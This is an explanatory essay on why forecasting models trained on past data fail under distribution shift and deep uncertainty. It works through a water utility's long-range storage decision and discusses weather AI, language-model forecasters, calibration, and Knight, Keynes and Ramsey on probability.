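# Limits of models trained on past data in forecasting and long-range planning

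## What a model trained on the past assumes about the future

A past-trained model is one whose parameters, or numerical settings, were fitted to data from before a certain date. Examples include an average of past river flows, a neural network trained on decades of atmospheric data, and a language model trained on text from the web. People now consult such models about next week's weather and next month's election, and also about decisions that will bind them for decades. Every forecast from such a model rests on an assumption about how far the future will resemble the data, and that assumption is usually weaker for forecasts further ahead.

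Suppose a water utility must decide how much storage to add, and wants the decision to hold until 2060. In its 60 years of records, the yearly inflow to its reservoirs averages 100 units, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a single year from the average) of 10. It also has an AI adviser, a language model that can search the news and run statistical software. Real utilities are commonly in this position. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued in *Stationarity is dead* (2008) that engineers throughout the developed world had designed water systems on the belief that rivers fluctuate within an unchanging range. The world was then spending over half a trillion US dollars a year on water infrastructure, according to a summary of the paper.

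### Fitting, and what it promises

Fitting a model means choosing the parameters that make its error on recorded cases small. The utility's simplest model has one parameter, the number it forecasts for every year. If error means the squared difference between forecast and inflow, the number with the smallest total error over the 60 years is the average inflow, 100. A neural network may have billions of parameters, which a training program adjusts in many small steps, also to make the error on recorded cases small.

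A model with enough parameters can reproduce its training data and still fail on new cases, so developers hold back a random part of the data and measure the error there. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) explain in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that this test depends on the new cases coming from the same distribution, meaning the same set of probabilities, as the old ones. They recall an early handwriting-recognition competition in which the training samples came from US Census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out samples of the workers' writing did substantially worse on the students' writing, which the held-out samples did not include.

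The error that matters to a user therefore has two sources, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, keeps apart. Let P stand for the probabilities that produced the training data and Q for those in force when someone uses the model. Then:

(error under Q − error on the records) = (error under P − error on the records) + (error under Q − error under P)

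Classical learning theory limits the first bracket on the right, which generally shrinks with more data. The second bracket comes from distribution shift, a difference between P and Q, and more data from P may not shrink it at all. It is also hard to measure in advance. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines systems that switch between a normal regime and a crisis, and concludes that training records of standard length do not allow a reliable estimate of the penalty from distribution shift before deployment. Estimating it would require a forecast of the future mix of regimes, which is itself uncertain.

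### Stationarity

For time-ordered data, the same-distribution condition amounts to assuming that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. In *All Change!*, the economists Hendry and Pretis (2016) use a practical version of this definition, which requires a constant mean and variance. They observe that dates carry no information about such a process because any stretch of the record looks like any other. Few real series are stationary. The average age at death in London, for example, was around 45 in the 1860s and is now closer to 80.

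If its inflows are stationary, the utility can infer a lot about future inflows from its 60 years of records. If the years are independent, their average has a standard error of 10/√60, or about 1.3 units, so the true mean very probably lies between 97 and 103. If the inflows also follow a bell curve, they fall below 80 units about once in 44 years. But if the mean drops to 90 while the spread stays at 10, they fall below 80 about once in six years. The utility should then expect about five such years in the 34 years to 2060, although it would have predicted fewer than one from records that accurately describe the 60 years they cover.

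A location shift is a sudden, lasting change in the average level of a quantity. Hendry and Pretis find that unanticipated location shifts usually lead to forecast failure, in which errors are systematically much larger than past errors would suggest.

Many forecasters assume less than stationarity. In the section of their forecasting textbook headed *What can be forecast?*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos point out that forecasts assume the environment will keep changing in the way it has been changing, and rarely that it will stay the same. A model with a trend can follow the water demand of a growing city for years, but it fails if the city stops growing, because its forecasts depend on the trend continuing.

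### Grading a forecast

Many of the utility's questions have yes-or-no answers (will inflow fall below 80 next year?), and the useful reply is a probability. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score takes the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages it over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose the adviser gives 70% to each of ten events and seven of them happen:

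If a model gives an event a 70% chance, its squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. If it makes this forecast for ten events and seven happen, its average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, which *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) uses as the baseline. So 0.21 is a weak result, even though the calibration in this example is perfect. To improve on it, the adviser would have to give high probabilities to the seven events that happened and low ones to the three that didn't. Forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's inflow, need a score that covers the whole range of possible values, usually the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

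Calibration is also measured against past data, so it can fail when conditions change. In the inflow example, the fitted model gives a year below 80 a probability of about 2%, which is well calibrated as long as the mean stays at 100. After the mean drops to 90, such years are seven times as likely as the model forecasts, and the utility will need some years of low inflow to detect the error.

### Three kinds of model

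The oldest kind is the statistical forecaster fitted to one series, which uses an average, a trend line or a seasonal pattern to forecast a quantity from its past values. Anyone can see what it assumes, but it uses no information outside the series. If a new law changes how much water farmers may take from a river, a forecast of the river's flow won't change until the flow itself does.

A learned simulator models a whole system and moves it forward in short steps. One example is AIFS, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF reports that in February 2025 it became the first global data-driven model in operational service at an international weather centre. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts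 the state six hours ahead. The developers first trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. For longer forecasts, the software feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. A second round of training, on data from 2016 to 2022, trained the network to work from its own output up to 72 hours ahead. Training on recent years also aligns such a model with the present climate, according to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026). Because the network learns its regularities from data, nothing guarantees that they respect physics. An earlier version frequently forecast negative rainfall until the developers built in limits.

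AIFS has since provided an unusually clear example of distribution shift. Each forecast starts from ECMWF's analysis, its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and in May 2026 ECMWF introduced a better way of producing it. In slides for its users, ECMWF (2026) confirmed that the new analysis was more accurate, but that AIFS forecasts became significantly worse when they started from it. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%. The old network had been fitted to the statistical properties of the old analysis, and those of the new one were different. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that this kind of mismatch can matter more the longer a fixed model stays in service.

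ECMWF fixed the problem, except for a small remainder in the Arctic, by training the network further on several months of data from the new system. The utility cannot do the same for its storage decision because data from 2050 does not exist yet.

The language model is the most flexible of the three. Its developers train it to predict the next word in large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and reason through problems. It can take account of a draft law or a court ruling before any effect shows up in the flow records. It is less useful for simply extrapolating numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds no established advantage over specialised forecasting models. It cites one study in which several forecasting systems did as well or better after the researchers removed the language model.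 A sensible utility would have its adviser call a statistical model to forecast inflows and use the language model to read the documents.

### New facts and old habits

Each of these models has a training cutoff, which is the date its training data end, and a horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the event it concerns. The horizon is at most 15 days for AIFS and up to 34 years for the utility.

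People usually use language models well after their training cutoffs. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tested five leading models on events that resolved from September 2026 onwards, 19 to 35 months after their developers' stated cutoffs. There is good evidence that search can help fill that gap. Alur and colleagues let their system search, which cut its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085 on questions from public prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 forecast events from January to March 2026 while news articles arrived day by day. Its top answer was right on 24.8% of the questions, and on 17.9% when the researchers withheld new articles. The choice of search service can matter more than the choice of model. In *ForecastGym* (2026), changing the search service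 moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models.

How a model interprets an article still depends on parameters fixed during training. *Hindcast* (2026) gave nine models access to Reddit posts from before each forecast date. Scores improved for eight of the nine, by as much as 23%, but forecasts about entertainment got worse because the models misread current posts, treating speculative hype as evidence.

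van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, separated the two things by experiment. They gave small open models the opening words "In 2021 there", with one year after another in place of 2021, and recorded whether a past or a present or future verb was likelier to come next. The year at which the past tense loses its lead is the model's implicit present. The researchers then put a different current year in the instructions. Asked directly for the year, the models gave the new one for 94.6% of the 351 years tried. The switch in verb tense moved to match in only 1.7%.

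Verb tense has little to do with hydrology, and larger models may behave differently, but other results point in the same direction. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents open models that give an outdated fact by default even though their parameters also hold the newer one. Thomas and colleagues trained separate small language models on web text from single years and found that each predicted text from distant years worse than text from nearby ones. The drop was larger for text from after the training year, which matters because models are always used after their training data was collected.

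The utility's adviser can use search to find last month's inflow and this year's climate studies. But patterns in text from before its training cutoff largely determine whether it treats five dry years as bad luck or as a lasting change, and most of that text comes from a period when dry spells ended.

### Forecasting and planning

A plan is a choice of what to do, so it needs forecasts that account for the effects of that choice. Goel and colleagues designed their test so that the models' predictions could not affect events, and they accept that this limits how far the results apply to decisions that change the world.

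Whether a water utility builds a reservoir will hardly affect inflow in 2045, but it will affect demand. With ample storage, the council may approve more housing and farmers may plant crops that need more water, while the higher bills that pay for the dam may persuade households to use less. The utility therefore needs one forecast of demand with the reservoir and another without it, and it will be able to check only one of them against what happens. Its records offer little evidence about the effect of building, because they cover only the results of earlier managers' decisions. If none of those managers built storage on this scale, no recorded year resembles the ones the plan would create. Hendry and Pretis describe the same problem in economic policy, where a central bank simulates a model to choose an interest rate, and changing the rate shifts the averages on which the model depends.

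A plan can be sound even when the forecasts are poor. If a utility and its critics cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities, a situation known as deep uncertainty, the utility can still look for a design that does tolerably well in most of the futures they fear.

The utility first sorts its questions by what anyone can know about them. It then looks for changes that would break its models, and tests the models beyond the range of their data and on past events that their training text did not cover. Next, it reads the adviser's forecasting record, decides how far to extend each trend, and allows for the reservoir's own effect on demand. Finally, it sets up a routine for noticing change and updating the forecasts and, when it cannot trust the probabilities, chooses a plan it can revise.

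## Sorting a plan's questions by what can be known

A language model will give a percentage for almost anything. The utility's adviser may estimate a 5% chance that next year's inflow falls below 80 units, and also a 5% chance that a pollutant nobody has yet identified will force a rebuild of the treatment works by 2060. Sixty years of measurements support the first estimate, but nothing comparable supports the second. The utility should therefore decide what kind of answer each question allows before asking it, because few readers will ask where a number came from once it is in the draft plan.

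### Kinds of ignorance

A few questions have known odds. The mechanism of a fair die or a lottery fixes the probabilities, and further study cannot improve on them. A water utility rarely faces such questions except when it samples at random, for example by drawing lots to choose which pipes to inspect.

Most questions involve both ignorance, which more data, better models or more thought could remove, and chance, which would remain for any forecaster with the information available at the time. Statisticians call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty in next year's inflow is mostly chance. Inflow varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10, and the estimated average has a standard error of 1.3. These errors are independent, so the forecast has a standard deviation of √(10² + 1.3²), or 10.08. Another 60 years of records would reduce it only to 10.04. A survey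 of the winter snowpack might reduce it far more, because it would add information that the annual totals do not contain.

That calculation assumes the average has not changed. Suppose the utility's hydrologists think there is a one-in-five chance that it has already dropped to 90. The chance that next year falls below 80 is then a weighted mix of the chances under each average, 0.8 × 2.3% + 0.2 × 15.9%, or about 5%, which is more than double the 2.3% they would estimate if they were sure the average had not changed.

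If the hydrologists cannot agree whether the probability is one in five or four in five, and no study would settle it before the decision is due, the utility faces deep uncertainty. Other outcomes cannot be assigned a probability at all because nobody has thought to describe them.

### Why some answers stay out of reach

Chaos is the best understood obstacle. A chaotic system magnifies small errors in measurements of its starting state, so a forecast goes wrong even if the model is perfect. If errors double every two days, measuring today's atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because an error grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Measuring it a million times more accurately would extend the forecast by about 40 days.

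Even this is too generous for the real atmosphere, judging by physics-based weather models. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when researchers start such a model from two almost identical states, the difference grows faster the smaller it is. Errors in the smallest motions grow fastest and spread to the larger ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total extension has a limit. If the first halving of the error added two days, the second added one, and each later halving added half as much as the one before, no number of halvings would add more than four days.

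AI weather models do not behave this way. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one on reconstructed past weather, and its forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed skilful for 9.1 days. Small errors in it grow at the same rate however small they start, much as in the simple doubling sum. The researchers trace both the accuracy and this uniform error growth to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motions. The network learns the average effect of those motions on large-scale weather but does not reproduce their rapid error growth. In Pangu-Weather, an established AI model, the version that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version, whose errors grew more like those of a physics model, stayed skilful for only 2.0 days.

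AI models have therefore improved forecasts without showing that the limit is gone. A model that barely reacts to tiny errors would make the weather look predictable for longer than it is, so its steadiness is poor evidence about the limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do think theories of predictability need another look, and they point out that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physics model. People can also call something unknowable too soon. One earlier estimate was that forecasting weather from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but current models do it with about 40.

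The utility's storage decision depends on how many years will be dry. Chaos alone does not rule out estimating that number, even though it prevents anyone from saying whether a given week in 2045 will be wet.

Other answers depend on choices that people have not yet made. The law on river abstraction in 2045 will depend on how legislators who are not yet in office respond to droughts that have not yet happened. Some people may also respond to the forecast itself. For example, a published warning of shortage could lead the council to restrict building, and so prevent the shortage.

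Future discoveries raise a more basic problem. Karl Popper's classic argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but we cannot predict now what we will only know later, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on such discoveries. In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay gives the example of the wheel, which people could not have imagined before it was invented. Popper's argument also applies to an AI adviser, since a model that could fully describe the desalination membrane of 2050 would already have invented it.

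The argument rules out predicting what a discovery will be, but people can still forecast some of its effects. An engineer may expect the cost of a technology to keep falling without knowing how, though that expectation depends on the past trend continuing.

Finally, the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. If a forecaster divides 100% among the outcomes on a list that omits a possible one, at least one of the probabilities is too high, and the forecaster can't tell which from the list. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, treated such events separately, as so unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

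### Whether every uncertainty has a probability

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from statistics. With uncertainty they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. A fire insurer knows roughly how many houses in ten thousand will burn, though not which ones. A government planning a new water law has no comparably large group of similar countries from which to estimate the law's effects.

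Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction. He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he considered the weather only moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability about a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention: "We simply do not know." People have to act anyway, and Keynes thought one way they cope is by treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience justifies, which models trained on past data also tend to do.

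His Cambridge colleague Frank Ramsey disagreed. He judged the strength of a belief by what a person will do because of it, including the bets they will accept. *The Next Swan*, an essay on his philosophy, quotes his warning that someone with incoherent beliefs risks having "a book made against him". Suppose a manager will buy or sell, for 60p each, a ticket that pays £1 if parliament passes a new water law by 2040 and another that pays £1 if it does not. Anyone can sell the manager both tickets for £1.20 and pay out only £1, whatever parliament does. The manager can avoid a sure loss only if the two prices add up to £1, as probabilities must.

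The statistician Leonard Savage later derived probabilities from choices in general (reviewed in Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*). He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if they had a probability for every event and a value for every outcome, and picked the option with the highest expected value. Under one of these axioms, if two options pay the same in some event, that payment should not affect the choice between them. On this view, the utility has a probability for the water law whether or not it states one. If it spends £10 million on a design change whose only benefit is to save £100 million if the law passes, it is acting as if the law had at least a 10% chance of passing.

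Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that break this link. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and you choose a bet from each row:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $100 if the ball is red | $100 if it is black |
| Second choice | $100 if it is red or yellow | $100 if it is black or yellow |

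Many people choose red in the first row, and black or yellow in the second. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Choosing red over black in the first row implies a belief that red is more likely. In the second row a yellow ball pays $100 either way, so choosing black or yellow implies a belief that black is more likely than red. These people seem to prefer known odds, and both bets they choose have them, since exactly 30 balls are red and exactly 60 are black or yellow.

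Their choices are a mistake under Savage's axioms. Ellsberg replied that many reasonable people have no wish to conform to the axioms in such cases, and that their choices are deliberate and orderly. Whoever is right about rationality, a single probability can leave out how much is unknown. One third is a sensible probability for both red and black, but the true share of black balls could be anything from zero to two thirds. The utility can ask its adviser for such a range along with the probability.

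Knight conceded that the distinction makes no difference to conduct in a single isolated case. It matters for a plan that covers many years, as the inflow example shows. For next year alone, a 5% chance of falling below 80 calls for the same precautions whether it comes from known odds or from doubt about the average. Over the 34 years to 2060, the expected number of such years is also the same, at 1.7. But the chance of five or more is under 3% if the odds are a known 5% a year and the years are independent. It is about 13% if the 5% comes from a one-in-five chance that the average has dropped to 90, because an error about the average affects every year and so does not cancel out.

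John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, took up Knight and Keynes's argument in a 2020 book. They accept that better information can resolve some uncertainty, and that probabilities can describe some of the rest, where a stable process generates the outcomes. They call the remainder radical uncertainty. In answer to Ramsey, Kay writes that rational people do not bet on most things, and that anyone who offers them a bet probably knows more than they do. This answer is less useful to a utility, because building the reservoir and not building it are both bets on the future.

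Kay's objection to simulation is harder to dismiss. Running invented numbers through a model thousands of times does not produce a probability distribution, because the numbers are still guesses, however many are tried. The same applies to language models. If the utility asks its adviser a hundred times what desalination will cost in 2055 and plots the replies, the chart shows the spread of the replies, which may be much narrower than the range of possible costs.

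Kay and King write in their book that the sensible reply to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years is "I don't know". UnHerd's reviewer gave a Bayesian answer, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts for what is different now. The reviewer counted perhaps two such crises in the past century and so started from 20% a decade. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) also defends stating probabilities for one-off events, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. Anyone can check the calibration of a forecaster who states many such probabilities.

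The reviewer also had a reply about unlisted outcomes. For the 2020 Bolivian presidential election, forecasters at the Good Judgment Project, which recruits and trains people to make probability forecasts, divided 97% among four named candidates and kept 3% for "Someone else or another outcome". This is good practice because it stops the named outcomes from taking all the probability. But it doesn't help a planner much, because nobody can prepare specifically for an unspecified outcome.

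Bayesians are right that one can always estimate a probability, but the estimate may be too imprecise to use. For example, if crises occurred in two of the past ten decades, and we have no other information and considered every rate equally plausible beforehand, the 90% range for the chance of a crisis per decade is about 8% to 47%. A utility could reasonably use that range to decide how much cash to hold in reserve, since it can revisit the decision every year, but it should be much more reluctant to rely on it when choosing the size of a dam, which is hard to change later.

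### How much room is left above the best forecasters

If most of the utility's ignorance is reducible, a better model would help a great deal, and waiting for one might be sensible. In 2026 the bloggers Daniel Reeves and Scott Alexander disagreed about how far AI forecasting can go.

The dispute began with *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010; unrelated to the *FutureSim* paper), which compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models. Its football model used three numbers: the share of games that home teams win, 58%, and each team's share of wins over its last 16 games. It subtracted the visitor's share from the home team's and added half the result to the 58%. A home team that had won 75% of its games therefore got a 70.5% chance against a team that had won 50%. In predicting the final margin, the markets' typical error was 13.3 points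 and the model's was 13.7, a gap of 3%. For the opening weekends of 97 films, a model that used only the number of screens and the number of web searches came within 6% of a prediction market. In all these contests, two or three facts supplied nearly all the predictive power.

Reeves applied the result to AI in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. Reeves argued that most predictions are about as hard as forecasting next month's weather, so AI forecasters will end up only slightly better than the best people. The claim covered the next couple of years, and Reeves allowed that an actual superintelligence might be different.

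Alexander, replying in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. He first questions how forecasting gains are measured. A model using only home advantage had a typical error of 14.5 points. Adding the teams' records cut that by 0.8 points, and the markets cut it by another 0.4. The markets' contribution is therefore half as large as the gain from knowing who is playing, so it no longer seems trivial.

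Alexander also objects that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep games even, which makes football unusually hard to predict. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. The gap was still small, with an error of 13.5 points for the simple model and 13.0 and 13.2 for the two markets. Alexander was not persuaded, and turned to Metaculus, a forecasting platform where most of the questions in the comparison concern geopolitics. Its professional forecasters beat a flat 50% guess by 0.13 on the Brier score, compared with 0.04 for the football markets. This is good evidence that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but weaker evidence that it's possible to forecast better than the best humans, since part of the difference comes from easy questions that any informed person would get right.

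Alexander estimated how much the best possible AI could improve on today's best forecasters by comparison with three past improvements: markets over simple models, an elite forecasting team called Samotsvety over ordinary professionals, and computers over humans at chess. If the AI's lead were similar, then for events that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%, it would on average say 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the comparison. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the 62% figure implies a Brier score of about 0.19 on questions the market puts at 50%, where the market scores 0.25, so even the largest of these gains would leave most of the uncertainty on a hard question. The analogies are rough, as Alexander admits, and they assume gains no greater than past ones.

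Neither writer has evidence about horizons of several decades. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might involve almost no irreducible chance, because someone who understood AI and economics well enough could work out the answer. That could be true of the part that follows from existing facts. But the answer also depends on inventions and laws that do not yet exist, and Popper's objection applies to that part however clever the forecaster is. Waiting for a better model is therefore reasonable for only some of the utility's questions.

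### A sorting test

To sort a question, a planner first writes it so that a stranger could later say what the answer was. If nobody could do that, there is nothing to forecast. The planner then looks for similar past cases and considers whether the process behind them will still be at work at the planning horizon. If it will, the planner asks for a probability, or a full distribution if the question is about a quantity. If the past cases match less closely, but information available before the decision would narrow the answer, the planner gets that information and asks for a range. If the answer depends mainly on a discovery or on choices nobody has made yet, the planner asks for scenarios, which are consistent descriptions of possible futures without probabilities.

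When it is unclear how to sort a question, a planner can ask for its probability twice, each time based on a different but equally sensible set of past cases. If the answers are 5% and 7%, either will do. If they are 5% and 40%, the number depends mostly on the choice of cases, and the question belongs with the scenarios.

Applied to five of the utility's questions, the test gives this:

| Question | Ask for | What to put to the adviser |
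|---|---|---|
| Next year's inflow | A probability | How likely is inflow below 80 units, if the average is still 100 and if it has dropped to 90? |
| Demand in five years | A range | If prices and planning rules stay as they are, what range has an 80% chance of containing demand? |
| Desalination cost in 2055 | Scenarios | What would have to happen for the cost to halve, or to double? |
| Future water law | Scenarios | Which changes would cut what we may take from the river, and who would have to agree to them? |
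| A pollutant not yet identified | Nothing | |

A forecast of next year's inflow can draw on 60 past cases and has a short horizon. The main dispute is whether the average has moved, and the question's wording makes that explicit. An answer that gives both 2% and 16%, with a weight for each, is more useful than a single 5%, because the utility can change the weights as evidence arrives.

Planners can reduce much of the uncertainty about demand in five years. The council already knows which housing schemes have permission, and the utility's meters show how use per household is changing. A price rise or a change in planning rules could still make the forecast wrong, so planners should state their assumptions about both alongside the range.

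The cost of desalination in 2055 is much like Keynes's example of the price of copper twenty years ahead, but nine years further out. It depends on energy prices and on membranes that nobody has designed yet. Physics helps a little by setting a minimum on the energy needed to separate salt from seawater with any equipment, but it doesn't limit how high the cost could go. The utility can already work out the cost below which desalination would be cheaper than the reservoir, then ask for scenarios above and below it.

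Questions about water law need to be split by date. If a bill is already before parliament, the record of earlier bills at the same stage gives a starting probability that it will pass, and a language model can read the draft and the debates. No one knows who will write the law in force in 2050 or which droughts they will respond to. Planners can still use scenarios to distinguish a modest cut in the utility's licence from the loss of its right to a whole river, which would require a different reservoir.

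For the unidentified pollutant, the utility should not ask for a probability, a concentration or a treatment cost, because the adviser would have to invent the pollutant to answer. It can ask which compounds toxicologists already suspect. Each compound the adviser names is then specific enough for the utility to sort questions about it like any others in the plan. The history of drinking-water standards may also show how often regulators add a substance, which would support a forecast that they will add something by 2060. That may be reason enough to leave empty ground beside the treatment works, though the forecast would not tell the utility what it will have to build there.

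## Finding which changes would break the model

The utility needs to judge whether the process that produced its past cases will still operate at the planning horizon. To do this, it has to know which parts of that process its model relies on, because a change that ruins one model may not harm another.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose the utility has two models of inflow. One is the simple average, which always forecasts 100 units. The other starts from a survey of the snowpack at the end of winter. Call the snowpack X, the input, and the following year's inflow Y, the outcome. The probability of any pair of values is a product of two parts:

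P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

P(X) describes how much snow falls, and P(Y given X) describes how much water reaches the reservoirs after a winter with that much snow. A change in P(X) alone is called a covariate shift, while a change in P(Y given X) is called a concept shift, or concept drift. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) observes that research on time-series forecasting has largely overlooked concept drift and concentrated on changes in the distributions of the series themselves.

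Suppose the snowpack varies around its average with a standard deviation of 8 units, each unit of snow adds one unit of inflow, and rain and evaporation add random variation with a standard deviation of 6. Inflow then has a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²), or 10, which matches the utility's records. The expected squared error is 100 for the average model and 36 for the snowpack model.

If winters turn milder and the snowpack falls by 15 units on average, mean inflow drops from 100 to 85. The average model still forecasts 100, so its expected squared error rises to 10² + 15², or 325. The snowpack model lowers its forecasts as the snowpack falls, and its error stays at 36, provided that a unit of snow still adds a unit of inflow in winters with so little snow. The same event is a location shift for the first model and a covariate shift for the second. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models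 in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) makes the general point that whether a break occurs depends as much on the model as on the process that generates the data.

Suppose instead that snowfall varies as before, but warmer springs halve the effect of each unit of snow above or below the average. This is a concept shift. The snowpack model now forecasts too much water after snowy winters and too little after dry ones. These errors average out to zero over the years, and the model's expected squared error rises only to 0.5² × 8² + 6², or 52.

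Finally, suppose farmers upstream gain the right to take 15 units a year from a river that nobody had taken water from before. The snow surveys look normal, but the forecasts are now 15 units too high on average, and the snowpack model's expected squared error rises to 36 + 225, or 261. No one could have predicted this error from the records alone, because they contain no year in which anyone took water.

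| Change | Pattern in the errors | Visible before outcomes arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Little change while the old relation holds, larger errors for inputs outside the past range | Yes, by comparing new inputs with old ones |
| Concept shift | Errors that depend on the input, such as forecasts too high after snowy winters | Not from the inputs |
| Location shift | Errors mostly in the same direction | Only if one of the inputs moves with it |
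| New variable | Errors that no recorded input explains | Not in the data, but perhaps in the news or in licence applications |

A location shift of this size soon shows in the average model's errors. With a mean of 85, about 93% of years fall below 100, so there is about a 71% chance that five years in a row will do so, compared with 3% if the mean had not moved.

An unrecorded variable that already affected the past data is easier to deal with than an entirely new one. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions about causes, a model's errors in its original setting reveal how strongly the outcome responds to an unrecorded cause. For example, the old errors would contain traces of farmers' water use if farmers had always taken varying amounts, but not if they had taken none.

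The same division applies to the language model, whose inputs are the question and the articles it finds. Its inputs shift if local newspapers close and more of those articles are press releases. If the articles read the same but the government now builds a third of the reservoirs it announces instead of two thirds, the relation between the articles and what gets built has shifted, and the articles may not show it.

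### Why shifts in the average do the most damage

In the example, a location shift raised the snowpack model's error far more than halving the effect of snow did. Clements and Hendry think this is typical. They list the main sources of forecast error and separate those that average out to zero from those that don't. Leaving out a variable whose average never changes makes forecasts less accurate, but no worse than the model's past fit would suggest. A change in the effect of an input also need not bias the forecasts. But an unanticipated location shift pushes the errors in the same direction each time, and Clements and Hendry call such shifts "the key culprit" when forecasts do worse than expected.

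A location shift also undermines the usual rule for making the best forecast. That rule is to forecast the conditional expectation, which is the average outcome over all cases that match what the forecaster knows. If m is that average and f is any forecast, then:

expected squared error = (random variation around m) + (m − f)²

The second term is zero when f equals m, so no other forecast based on the same information does better. But m has to be next year's average, and the forecaster can only estimate it from earlier years. Hendry (2017) writes in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* that using the true average would take "a crystal ball". The theorem is still valid, but it depends on a condition that may not hold. Similarly, the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees depends on the surface being flat, so it fails on a globe.

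Once the average has moved, a crude method can beat a good model. If a utility uses last year's inflow as its forecast, the expected squared error is 200, because the two years' inflows vary independently, each with a variance of 100. In normal times, that is far worse than the snowpack model's 36. From the second year after the farmers start taking water, it is better than the snowpack model's 261, although the snowpack model still describes the effect of snow correctly.

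Many economic models have a long-run average built in and forecast a return to it, which makes their errors worse when the average shifts. The Bank of England replaced its main model after the 2008 financial crisis, but according to Hendry, the replacement also failed when researchers ran it over the crisis years. It forecast rising output while actual output was falling sharply. Investment managers complained at the time about a series of events many standard deviations from the past average. Hendry replies that even a distribution prone to extremes would rarely produce several in a row in the same direction, but that such events are ordinary if the average has shifted.

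British wages show how much a modest shift can matter over a long horizon. Hendry and Pretis split UK data for 1860 to 2014 at 1945 and find that real (inflation-adjusted) wages grew by 0.7% a year before the split and 1.8% a year after it. In any single year, that difference would have been easy to mistake for noise. But an economist who extended the earlier rate from 1945 would have forecast real wages in 2014 at about 1.6 times their 1945 level, while at the later rate they reached about 3.4 times that level.

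This evidence comes mostly from economics and concerns errors in the central forecast. A utility also has to consider how much inflow varies around that forecast. If the standard deviation of inflow rose from 10 to 15 while the mean stayed at 100, the errors would still average zero, but the chance of a year below 80 would rise from 2.3% to 9.1%. The drop in the mean to 85 would raise it to 31%, so the location shift is the greater danger here, but a change in spread is also worth looking for.

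### What past data cannot decide

Hendry and Pretis describe the forecaster's problem as finding relations that survive long enough to be useful. Past data can show that a relation has survived so far, but the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that experience cannot justify expecting it to continue. Our evidence that the future resembles the past is that it has done so before, and anyone who relies on that evidence already assumes that it will do so again.

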